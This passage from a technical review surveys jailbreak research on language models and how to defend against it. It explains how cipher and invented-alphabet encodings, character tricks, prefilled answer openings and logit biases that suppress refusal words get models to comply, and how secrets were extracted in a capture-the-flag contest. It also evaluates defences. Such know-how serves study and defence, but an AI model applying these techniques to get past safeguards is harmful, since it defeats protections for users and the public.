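If mismatched generalisation is the cause, an encoded request should succeed only when the model can decode it and its safety training does not extend to that encoding. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2023 by sending 32 harmful requests in plain words and in Base64. They labelled an outcome unclear if, for example, the model did not understand the request.

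| Model | Complied, plain words | Complied, Base64 | Unclear, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared safe only because it could not read the encoded requests. GPT-4 could read them and complied far more often than with plain-text requests. With a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, 62% of GPT-4's outcomes were unclear, and Wei and colleagues suggested that a later model might learn to follow it. They expected models to keep gaining such abilities, each of which safety training would have to cover.

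These results fit the prediction, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called the account a hypothesis in 2025.

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) introduced CipherChat, a method for conversing with models in cipher, and applied it to GPT-4 using Morse code and a letter-shifting cipher. Its results also varied with the models' ability. Of the other models tested, including Llama 2, only Claude 2 could converse in numeric character codes, and none could use the letter-shifting cipher.

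These early attacks relied on encodings that the model had already learned in training. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) removed that limit by inventing a random alphabet and teaching it to the model through examples in the prompt. A bijection is a one-to-one match, here between letters and their replacements. The attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 20.9% for an attacker who could choose among 11 known encodings.

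In the 86.3% figure, a request counts as broken if any of 20 attempts worked. On every model tested, repetition more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt. The judging was strict, though. People reviewed every answer that a model had marked as unsafe and kept only those that were practical, specific and factually correct.

### Overload as a rival explanation

Huang and colleagues doubted that mismatched generalisation explained their results. They proposed that translating to and from an unfamiliar alphabet takes up so much of a model's limited computation that the model becomes worse at other tasks, including recognising harmful requests. In support, they showed that models scored lower on a general knowledge test as the alphabets became harder. The smaller models mostly refused harmful requests when the alphabet was easy, complied most often when it was moderately hard, and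 produced nonsense when it was very hard.

The older account could also explain this pattern. The easy alphabets changed only a few letters, so the text still looked much like the plain requests in safety training, and both explanations predict more refusals for such text. A better test would use an encoding that a model reads easily but that its safety training left out. Base64 on GPT-4 may have come close to this, and GPT-4 often failed to refuse those requests. Both causes could also contribute.

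The two explanations suggest different defences. Developers can try to fill a gap in safety training with more varied examples, but if the problem is overload, giving a model more time to reason might help even without new examples. The tests by Fu and colleagues give some support to the overload explanation, since GPT-oss-120b handled scattered requests more safely when it reasoned for longer.

### Whether stronger models are more exposed

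Stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put harmless biology questions through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, and measured how much accuracy each Claude model lost. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Transcripts showed that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

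The loss was greater on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall, so a cipher may still hinder an attacker who wants help with a hard problem. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on that loss when arguing that a model is safe.

This study used harmless questions, so it measured what a model can do under a cipher, not whether it refuses. Huang and colleagues measured harmful answers, and their attack's peak success rate was highest on the most capable model in each family. But they matched the difficulty of the alphabet to the model, so an attack on a stronger model could use a harder alphabet. Their result shows that an adaptive attacker can benefit from a model's ability, but not that a stronger model is more likely to comply with a harmful request in any given cipher.

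Recent models respond very differently to the same disguise. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about changes to token probabilities, but one of its baselines is an existing method that reverses text. The table shows the method's average harm scores on three sets of requests, on a scale from 1 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request).

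| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.45 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.97 | 2.3 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.51 |

GLM-5 scored 4.11 on AdvBench and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.44, close to the bottom of the scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash can likely read reversed text, so its low score probably reflects refusals or filtering by the service. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the answers, including its own. The paper's table also gives no scores for the same requests in plain words, so some of GLM-5's score may reflect requests it would have answered anyway. The models also ran on different services, which may filter differently.

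These studies suggest that more capable models lose an accidental protection that weaker models get from failing to understand disguised requests. Whether this makes a stronger model more exposed depends on whether it judges a decoded request as it would the same request in plain text. GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash seem to differ greatly here.

### Four classes of attack on seven open models

Encodings are one kind of character-level trick. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, August 2025) compared these tricks in more than 2,800 attempts on seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. Its Unicode class covers invisible characters and direction controls, and its structural class covers reordered letters, broken-up words and unusual spaces. The averages below give each model equal weight.

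| Class of attack | Average success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode | 54.6% | 4% (gpt-oss-20b) | 84% (DeepSeek-R1 7B) |
| Lookalike letters | 56.0% | 10% (gpt-oss-20b) | 92% (Mistral 7B) |
| Structural | 64.9% | 32% (gpt-oss-20b) | 86% (DeepSeek-R1 14B) |
| Encoding | 66.0% | 28% (gpt-oss-20b) | 94% (Phi-3 3.8B) |

Encodings come first by only 1.1 percentage points, and all the attempts started from ten base prompts, so one or two unusual prompts could change the order. Sarabamoun also concludes that encodings significantly outperform traditional jailbreaks based on meaning, but none of the four classes contains such a jailbreak.

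The success rates are probably too high because the scoring relied mostly on keywords, which can inflate results, as Jiang and colleagues found with Vicuna. Sarabamoun also did not report how often the models answered plain-text versions of the same ten prompts, so Mistral 7B's average of 85.5% across the classes could come largely from generally weak safety training.

The differences between models are more informative than the ranking of the classes. Gpt-oss-20b had the lowest rate in every class and averaged 18.5%. Size explained little of the variation, since the DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 78.0%, 40.0%, 78.5% and 64.0%, respectively. Sarabamoun plausibly attributes the variation to differences in training and design, but the study did not test this.

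The DeepSeek models often decoded a request correctly in their written reasoning, noted that it might be harmful, and began to comply before correcting themselves. A system that shows this reasoning to users, or passes it to other software, could release material that the final answer leaves out.

### Decoding before filtering

One defence is to translate a disguised request into plain words and have a guardrail check the translation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind, Not Weak* on two small models that accept images as well as text. Each model first transcribed any text in an image, then restated the request plainly without answering it. A guardrail judged the restatement, and the model answered the original message only if the guardrail approved.

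The team used 11 disguises, including Base64, formal logic, computer code and text inside pictures. An attacker can try them all, so the team counted a request as broken if any one of them worked:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\max_{a \in A} s_a(b)$$

Here *B* is the set of requests, *A* is the set of disguises, and *s* is 1 if disguise *a* works on request *b* and 0 if it fails. Suppose there are five requests and five disguises, and each disguise works on a different request. The average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries every disguise succeeds on all five requests. In the experiments, the average was about a quarter of the success rate of an attacker who tried every disguise.

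The next table shows the results for two guardrails placed in front of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With no guardrail, 89% of the disguised harmful requests succeeded, and the model refused 25.8% of the harmless requests.

| What the guardrail checks | WildGuard: harmful requests broken | WildGuard: harmless requests refused | Llama Guard 3: harmful requests broken | Llama Guard 3: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
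| The message as sent | 77% | 48.2% | 66% | 29.0% |
| The decoded request | 68% | 62.3% | 78% | 33.2% |
| The decoded request and the text before decoding | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 35.5% |

Decoding helped WildGuard a little but made Llama Guard 3 worse, mainly because of requests disguised as computer code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these in their original form but only 21% after the model restated them, because the restatement lost details that the guardrail had recognised. Checking both versions restored those details, but it also gave the guardrails more text to flag, and WildGuard then refused most of the harmless requests. Those requests came from a deliberately difficult set, so the refusal rate on ordinary messages would probably be lower.

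Transcription helped more clearly with images. Guardrails that read only text had blocked none of the requests hidden in images, because they never received the words. With a transcript, they blocked 67–90%. But the share of harmless image requests they blocked also rose, by 9 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 69 for WildGuard.

Across all five guardrails and both models, no setup brought the share of broken requests down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless ones. Stronger models might restate requests more accurately. The design also checked only inputs, so the figures don't show how much an output filter would add.

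### Lessons from the SaTML competition

In a public competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, teams hid a short secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B and tried to stop other teams from extracting it. Each defence could combine instructions to the model, a filter written in Python and a filter that used a language model.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report, covers 137,063 conversations between attackers and 44 defences. Only 4% of the conversations revealed a secret, but every defence failed at least once. About 15% of the successful conversations contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. Tests that send a single message can therefore miss attacks that develop over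 several messages.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis by one of the competition's prize-winning attackers, sorts the successful methods into four classes:

- requests written as computer code
- characters written as numbers
- words split into pieces
- requests presented as part of legitimate testing or debugging

Maloyan argues that normalisation counters the first three classes. A filter can put code into a standard form, turn numbers back into letters and rejoin split words. The fourth class survives normalisation because its wording is already plain and the deception lies in the claimed purpose. For this class, Maloyan recommends strictly separating the operator's instructions from the user's text, which current models can't fully do.

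In a controlled test, three layers of defence reduced the attack success rate from about 90% to 15–25%, and no combination of filters blocked all four classes. The thesis gives no separate figures for normalisation, so the claim that it works against the first three classes is supported only by argument. In both of the thesis's examples, the model disguised the secret in its answer, once as numbers and once as a list of separate characters. Cleaning the user's message would not have stopped either leak if the request was in plain words. The output filter would have needed to decode the answer.

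The competition is also unusually hard for defenders. An attacker can extract a six-character secret in far more forms than a page of detailed instructions, and needs only one leak to succeed. The results show how easily filters miss disguised text, but they are a poor measure of how often attackers would obtain harmful advice.

### Why no list of decoders is complete

One winning SaTML defence searched the model's answers for the secret in plain text and in three standard encodings, including Base64. One winning attack used an encoding made up during the conversation, in which ordinary words stood for the secret's characters. A defender's list of known encodings can't include one that an attacker invents later.

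The number of possibilities is enormous. Even if an attacker only swaps the 26 letters of the English alphabet among themselves, there are

$$26! \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$$

possible alphabets. An attacker can also replace letters with numbers, symbols or words, or hide the message in the first letter of every line.

A filter that could try every substitution alphabet would still fail, because it would find forbidden words everywhere. For any three-letter word with no repeated letter, such as "cat", some alphabet decodes it to "owl". The filter needs the specific rule the sender used, which the main model can have from its training or from an explanation in the prompt.

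Some detectors avoid the problem by looking for unusual text instead of decoding it. *Broken-Token* counts characters per token, so it needs no list of encodings. But it depends on the text looking unusual, so it may miss an encoding made of ordinary words.

Decoders for common formats are still worth having because they need few resources and stop attackers who copy published methods. Sarabamoun also recommends that systems refuse to decode suspicious material by default and apply every safety check to whatever they do decode. A service that answers questions about train times could follow this advice and lose little usefulness, but a programming assistant could not refuse so readily because developers often have good reasons to paste encoded data.

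### Checking answers and broadening safety training

Output checks can help with disguised requests, as with long ones, if the model answers in plain words. An encoded answer is harder to check because it may look like gibberish to the filter. The filter must either be able to decode the answer or be set to block text it can't decode.

A filter as capable as the main model may still miss a cipher. Huang and colleagues put guardrails on the input and output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave each one the whole conversation, including the explanation of the invented alphabet. Without guardrails, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of requests with six attempts at each. Guardrails based on the same model lowered that by only about 10 percentage points and tripled the computation. Guardrails based on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only by blocking almost everything, including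 96% of harmless requests. This suggests that a filter must not only match the model's ability, as Wei and colleagues called for, but also apply that ability to the disguised text.

Anthropic's more recent classifiers did better. Zhu and colleagues tested 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models and had the company's deployed classifier score each request together with its answer. For most ciphers, the classifier blocked nearly all attempts. A few complex ciphers got past it 52–92% of the time, but the models lost about a third of their normal accuracy when using them. The test was small and covered only biology, so it doesn't show that the same approach would protect against every kind of harmful request.

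Rivasseau (2026) reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could learn ciphers from the prompt alone, and that the encrypted text got past commercial classifiers.

Broader safety training would address the original gap by teaching models to refuse based on a request's meaning, whatever its form. Wei and colleagues saw the limits of narrower training in Claude v1.3, which refused every role-play attack they tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but still complied with many encoded requests. Training on a few popular ciphers could leave a similar gap. A developer would need to train on many forms and then test on encodings left out of training. The tests would also need to include harmless encoded questions, to check that the model has not learned to refuse anything unusual.

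None of these studies ran that test. The low scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b suggest that much better resistance is possible, but don't show how the developers achieved it. Until there is direct evidence, operators have more reason to rely on a capable filter that judges the request and answer together, with decoders for common formats as an inexpensive addition.

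## Changing token probabilities and supplying the start of an answer

An attacker can also write the request in plain words and interfere with the answer, either by changing the scores the software uses to pick each token or by writing the first words of the answer and letting the model continue. Both methods work well on open-weight models, partly because refusal often depends on the first few words of the answer. Recent defences stop most of the attacks researchers have tried against them, but people who run a model themselves can switch some of these defences off. A company that hosts a model can avoid much of the problem by not offering the settings that allow these attacks, and Anthropic has withdrawn several.

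### How a bias changes the odds

When one token's probability is divided by another's, the sum in the softmax formula cancels out:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}$$

This ratio is the odds of token *i* against token *j*. If the software adds a number *b* to the logit of token *i*, the odds become

$$e^{(z_i + b) - z_j} = e^{b}\cdot\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

The bias therefore multiplies the odds of token *i* against every other token by *e* to the power *b*, whatever the original logits were. The odds between any two of the other tokens stay the same.

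Suppose a model has written "Young owls sleep in" and can continue only with "trees", which has a logit of 5, or "barns", which has a logit of 3. The odds of "barns" against "trees" are about 0.14, which gives "barns" a probability of 12%. Adding 3 to the logit of "barns" multiplies the odds by *e*³, or about 20. The odds rise to 2.7 and the probability to 73%.

Temperature affects all tokens, since a temperature of *T* raises the odds between any two of them to the power 1/*T*. Two other common settings shorten the list of candidates. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

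### What customers and operators can change

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* explains how customers set a logit bias. The customer lists token IDs and gives each a value from −100 to 100, which the service adds to that token's logit before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 make a token somewhat more or less likely, while values near 100 or −100 should force or ban it.

The customer chooses these values before the answer begins and can't adjust them as the text develops, but whoever operates the inference software can change them during generation.

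| What changes | API customer | Operator of the inference software |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | A fixed bias on chosen tokens, if the service offers it | Any logit, by any amount, with a new decision at every step |
| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings, within the service's limits | Any rule for picking the next token |
| Start of the answer | Only if the service allows prefill | Always |
| Form of the answer | A required format, if the service offers it | Any restriction on any token |
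| Guardrails | No control over those the provider imposes | Can remove them |

The operator may be a company that sells access to the model. With open-weight models, it may also be the attacker.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its answers with a single phrase.

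They then took the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, and began each answer with a refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A few words made a model without safety training look fairly safe because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

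The researchers also compared each trained model with its base version at every token of a set of harmful answers. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities *p* is from another set *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% where the base model gives it 50%, and only one other token is possible, the divergence is about 0.37. In the experiments, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

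Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.9 once that token is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009, so the model appears safe. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the model completes the harmful answer with a probability of 0.9.

Qi and colleagues traced the problem to how developers train models. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once its answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, training has few harmful openings to penalise.

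Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. Repeating the training with a penalty on large changes to token probabilities, set much higher for the first five tokens, raised the share only to 4.6%. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model could use a similar penalty.

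### Measuring the preference for refusal

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, put a number on a model's preference for refusing at the first token. They took the highest logit among words that usually begin a refusal (the set *R*) and subtracted the highest among words that usually begin a compliant answer (the set *A*):

$$\Delta = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{a \in A} z_a$$

They compared base and safety-trained models from three families on 520 toxic prompts. Safety training widened this gap on 97.5–99.8% of the prompts. The last column of the table gives the median gap after training as odds.

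| Model | Median gap, base model | Median gap, after training | Odds of the refusal word after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | About 4 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | About 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | About 2.7 million to 1 |

A developer can calculate the gap without generating an answer, then use it to compare versions of a model or look for prompts on which refusal is weak. As Li and Liu acknowledge, it describes only the first token. A prefill skips that token, so a model with a very wide gap may still comply. A large enough logit bias can also reverse the preference, and the bias range OpenAI documents is far wider than any of these median gaps.

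### Forcing words and drawing again

*Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) reviews several attacks that change logits during an answer. One of them, enforced decoding, raises the scores of words that suggest cooperation and steers the model away from words that suggest refusal. Another lowers the scores of common refusal words. An agreeable opening alone may not be enough, because some models still refuse in the next sentence. Attacks that keep changing logits throughout the answer are therefore harder to stop.

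A cruder attack leaves the individual logits alone and varies the sampling settings, drawing many answers until one avoids the refusal. In tests by Qi and colleagues, this succeeded on 54.9% of one set of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and 84.3% of another. Shallow alignment may explain this, since an answer that doesn't open with the usual refusal phrase may go on to be harmful. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that most of the apparent gain from this kind of attack came from repeated tries. Restricting temperature may therefore do little if the provider still allows unlimited retries.

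### Prefill attacks on 50 open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefill attacks. The researchers, who work at the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six providers, mainly with 179 requests about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. They wrote five versions of each kind, so every request got 115 attempts. They also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, which makes the comparison fairer than many in this field. They counted an answer as a success only if two separate guardrail models classified it as seriously harmful.

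Every model was vulnerable. With the best kind of prefill for each model, the success rate was about 32% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, 74% on GLM-4.7 and more than 90% on several others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. When one success in 115 attempts was enough, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the large recent models and reached 75% even on Qwen3-Next Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 attempts without prefill, so prefill was not always the main cause.

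Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that training matters more than size.

Across six recent models, a generic agreeable prefill succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, compared with 73.7% for the most effective kind of prefill. Newer models may therefore depend less on their first few words than Llama 2 did, while remaining vulnerable to more elaborate openings.

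Models that reason before answering gave mixed results. Several produced harmful material in their reasoning but then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because the person running the model can read the reasoning. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the same output might do no harm.

Prefills in GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning succeeded 25% of the time. When the attack left the model no reasoning stage, the rate rose to at least 99%. The model's protection seems to depend heavily on reasoning about the request before answering. Skipping this stage also made the model less capable. With almost all the prefills, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%. That loss matters less for requests that need only factual recall, and a prefill written specifically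 for this model reached 92.2% with a much smaller loss.

The study relied on automated judges and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, though the researchers expect that most were. The requests also asked for general information more than difficult technical reasoning. People who have a model's weights don't need prefill, because they can modify the weights to remove refusals. Three models modified this way answered 78.2–98.3% of the same requests. Prefill is easier because it needs no change to the model, but blocking it would not make open weights safe against a determined user.

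### Three defences, before and after

Researchers have proposed several kinds of defence. Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Rachidy and colleagues trained models to answer a related but harmless question instead. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, corrected the model's internal state while it ran, without changing its weights. The table shows attack success rates with and without each defence, and the ranges cover different test sets or prefill lengths.

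| Defence | Model | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Llama 2 7B | Prefill of 5–40 tokens | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Recovery training | Llama 2 7B | Forced opening, refusal words suppressed | 92.6% | 59.4% |
| Strategic Deflection | Llama 2 7B | Forced opening, refusal words suppressed | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Strategic Deflection | Llama 3.2 3B | Forced opening, refusal words suppressed | 89.3% | 8.5% |
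| Strategic Deflection | Mistral 7B | Forced opening, refusal words suppressed | 94.7% | 13.1% |
| J-Anchor | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5 4B | Short prefill | 54.1–89.0% | 0–3.8% |
| J-Anchor | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5 4B | Prefill of 500 tokens | 83.0–94.0% | 0–2.5% |
| J-Anchor | Qwen3 8B | Prefill of 500 tokens | 81.8–90.7% | 1.0–11.5% |

The tests used different models, requests and judges, so most of these rows cannot be ranked against each other. The exception is the forced opening on Llama 2 7B, where Rachidy and colleagues tested recovery training alongside their own method.

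### Training a model to recover

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, which ordinary training does not. Each example contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Qi and colleagues used 256 such examples. Half the time an example was drawn for training, the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1–100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary questions paired with its original answers.

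The method also reduced the success rate of attacks that change sampling settings, from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on the other. The retrained model's answers were slightly worse, beating those of a standard comparison model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. But the test prefills were no longer than 40 tokens, well within the range used in training, so the results don't show how well the method would work against much longer ones.

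More recent work still treats shallow alignment as typical of language models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety decision near the start of the response but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request. Training changed the token probabilities throughout this assessment, as measured by KL divergence, with the largest change around the decision. That makes the decision less dependent on a single phrase. An attacker who can write the start of a response might also be able to write the assessment, so this design also needs testing against prefills made to target it.

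### Why refusal can't bind someone who controls every token

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the inference software chooses one. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so an attacker who controls the software can always choose tokens other than those of a refusal.

Suppose a publisher trains an assistant not to reveal how a story about an owl ends, and a reader asks for the ending. The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 98%, the first word of the true ending 1.5%, and the first word of a vague summary 0.5%. If the reader can ban "Sorry", the other two probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. More refusal training might raise "Sorry" to 99.8%, but if the other two keep their ratio of three to one, banning "Sorry" still gets the reader the true ending 75% of the time.

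Recovery training has the same weakness. The model may return to a refusal after the opening, but an attacker who changes the logits at every step can suppress that refusal as well. Rachidy and colleagues make this argument and support it with a test in which the attack still succeeded 59.4% of the time against recovery training.

An attacker who chose every word without using the model's probabilities would be writing the text alone and would learn nothing. This control is therefore useful only if the model ranks the harmful content above the alternatives left after the attacker removes refusals, so a defence can try to change that ranking. In the story example, training that made the vague summary three times as likely as the true ending would reduce the reader's chance of getting that ending from 75% to 25%, even with "Sorry" banned.

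### Deflecting the request

The training data for Strategic Deflection pairs two answers to the same harmful request, both starting with the same agreeable phrase. The preferred answer addresses a harmless version of the question, and the other does what the attacker asked. If the request is about robbing a museum, the preferred answer describes how museums protect their collections. Rachidy and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests with 34 opening phrases to make 3,400 pairs.

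For each pair, training reduces the following quantity:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y^{+}) - \log \pi(y^{-})]\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y^{+})$$

Here *π* is the probability the model gives to an answer, *y*⁺ is the harmless answer and *y*⁻ is the harmful one. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* and *λ* are fixed settings. The first term shrinks as the harmless answer becomes more likely relative to the harmful one. The second rewards a high probability for the harmless answer, which helps keep the model's writing fluent. When Llama 3.2 3B was trained on the same data with direct preference optimisation, a more common method, the attack success rate was 72.6%, compared with 8.5% for the method described here.

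The retrained models scored about as well as before on short tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They still openly refused 85.6–98.0% of harmful requests made with no attack.

The results are encouraging, but the test attack used an agreeable opening similar to those in training and suppressed only words related to refusal. An adaptive attacker could try to suppress the deflections too. Deflection could also mislead honest users. If the model misjudges a legitimate question, it may answer a different one, and the user may not notice. An open refusal at least makes clear that the model has not answered. The general tests that Rachidy and colleagues used would not detect this problem.

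### Restoring the refusal signal as the model runs

J-Anchor is based on how a model's internal state changes during a prefill attack. Yang and colleagues studied this with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the internal state into words from the model's vocabulary. They tracked a refusal signal, linked to words such as "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, linked to words such as "dangerous". Both weakened as the model processed the harmful opening, but only the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests. The models still carried information that the request was harmful, but it no longer led to a refusal.

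The defence measures both signals just before the answer begins, when the attacker's opening has not yet affected them. If neither signal is strong, it leaves the request alone. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal. In simplified form, the target and the correction at each later token *t* are

$$z^{*} = \rho\,\max(z_{\text{refusal}},\, z_{\text{harm}}), \qquad c_t = \max(0,\; z^{*} - z_t)$$

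where *ρ* sets the strength of the defence and *zₜ* is the current refusal signal. The signals are in standard deviations above the average for harmless text. Suppose the refusal signal starts at 1.5, the harmfulness signal at 2, and *ρ* is 2. The target is then 4. If the refusal signal falls to 0.5 during the prefill, the software adds 3.5. Once the model is writing freely, the software intervenes only if the signal drops below its starting level.

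Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Qwen3.5 4B. When they left the harmfulness signal out of the target, the success rate of 500-token prefills rose from 0–1.0% to 9.0–23.9%, which supports the idea that the remaining harmfulness signal is useful. When they applied the correction to every request, including harmless ones, accuracy on a maths test fell from 87% to 43%. In a separate check of the full method on all four models, maths accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points.

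The defence raised wrongful refusals by 0–5.3 percentage points on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. How well this compares with other defences depends on which model judges the refusals. On Gemma 4, a rival method that repeatedly rechecks the request during the answer appeared to refuse 60.4% of one harmless set, compared with 16.0% for J-Anchor. With a different judge, the figures were 12.8% for the rival and 15.6% for J-Anchor, so J-Anchor's large advantage disappeared.

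Yang and colleagues also tried other jailbreaks on Qwen3.5 4B. They had prepared the single-message attacks against the undefended model, so those tests provide little evidence of how well the defence resists an adaptive attacker. In a more demanding test, they used an automated attacker that adjusted its messages to the defended model's replies over several turns. Combined with a long prefill, this attack succeeded in 14 of 100 conversations, compared with 89 without the defence. In 13 of the 14, the initial check never flagged the request as risky. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably target that check.

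J-Anchor is part of the inference software, so someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. It would be most useful to a company that hosts a model and wants to keep offering prefill.

### Required formats and forced tools

Some interfaces let a customer control the form of an answer more directly. With OpenAI's structured output, the customer supplies a schema that describes the fields the answer must contain. In strict mode, the answer always follows the schema. Another setting forces the model to call a particular tool.

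Like a prefill, these features rule out some answers before the model begins, possibly including a refusal written as an ordinary sentence. Structured output is therefore another plausible route for attacks, although none of the studies above tested it. OpenAI's message format has a separate field for refusals, which could let a model refuse without breaking the schema. Providers can run their usual refusal tests with each feature switched on to check whether the model still refuses.

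### Settings that providers have withdrawn

In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic offered prefill for Claude to give customers more control over its answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, several newer models no longer accept prefill or other similar settings.

| Entry in 2026 | Models | What the API no longer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefill |
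| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8, and already Opus 4.7 | Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Prefill |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Forcing the model to use a tool |

Anthropic gives no safety reason for the changes in these entries. The June entry lists prefill with restrictions on how customers control the models' reasoning, so the motive may have been technical. In place of forced tool use, Anthropic directs customers who need a fixed format to structured output and a strict mode for tools, which both remain available.

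If an API rejects prefill for a model, attackers cannot carry out a direct prefill attack on that model through the API. Customers may still be able to submit invented earlier turns, which is how Zhu and colleagues attacked Claude Opus 4. Removing only numerical outputs such as logprobs, which can also reveal information about the model, is not enough either. Wang and colleagues showed that this class of attack remained possible when probabilities were hidden but prefill was still allowed.

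OpenAI's position is less clear. In November 2026 its API reference still listed logit bias and temperature, with GPT-6 Astra among the available models. According to the reference, support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, but the entry on logit bias does not list which models accept it. In August 2025, Microsoft's guide to OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud service listed logit bias, temperature, top-p and logprobs as unsupported.

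Some of these restrictions depend on whether reasoning is on. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, indicates that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p with reasoning off. Another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more models now do the same. These are customers' observations and don't settle whether current models accept logit bias. A developer can test this by sending a harmless request with a logit bias to the exact model and reasoning setting in use, and checking whether the API rejects it or the answer changes.

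## What published token probabilities give away

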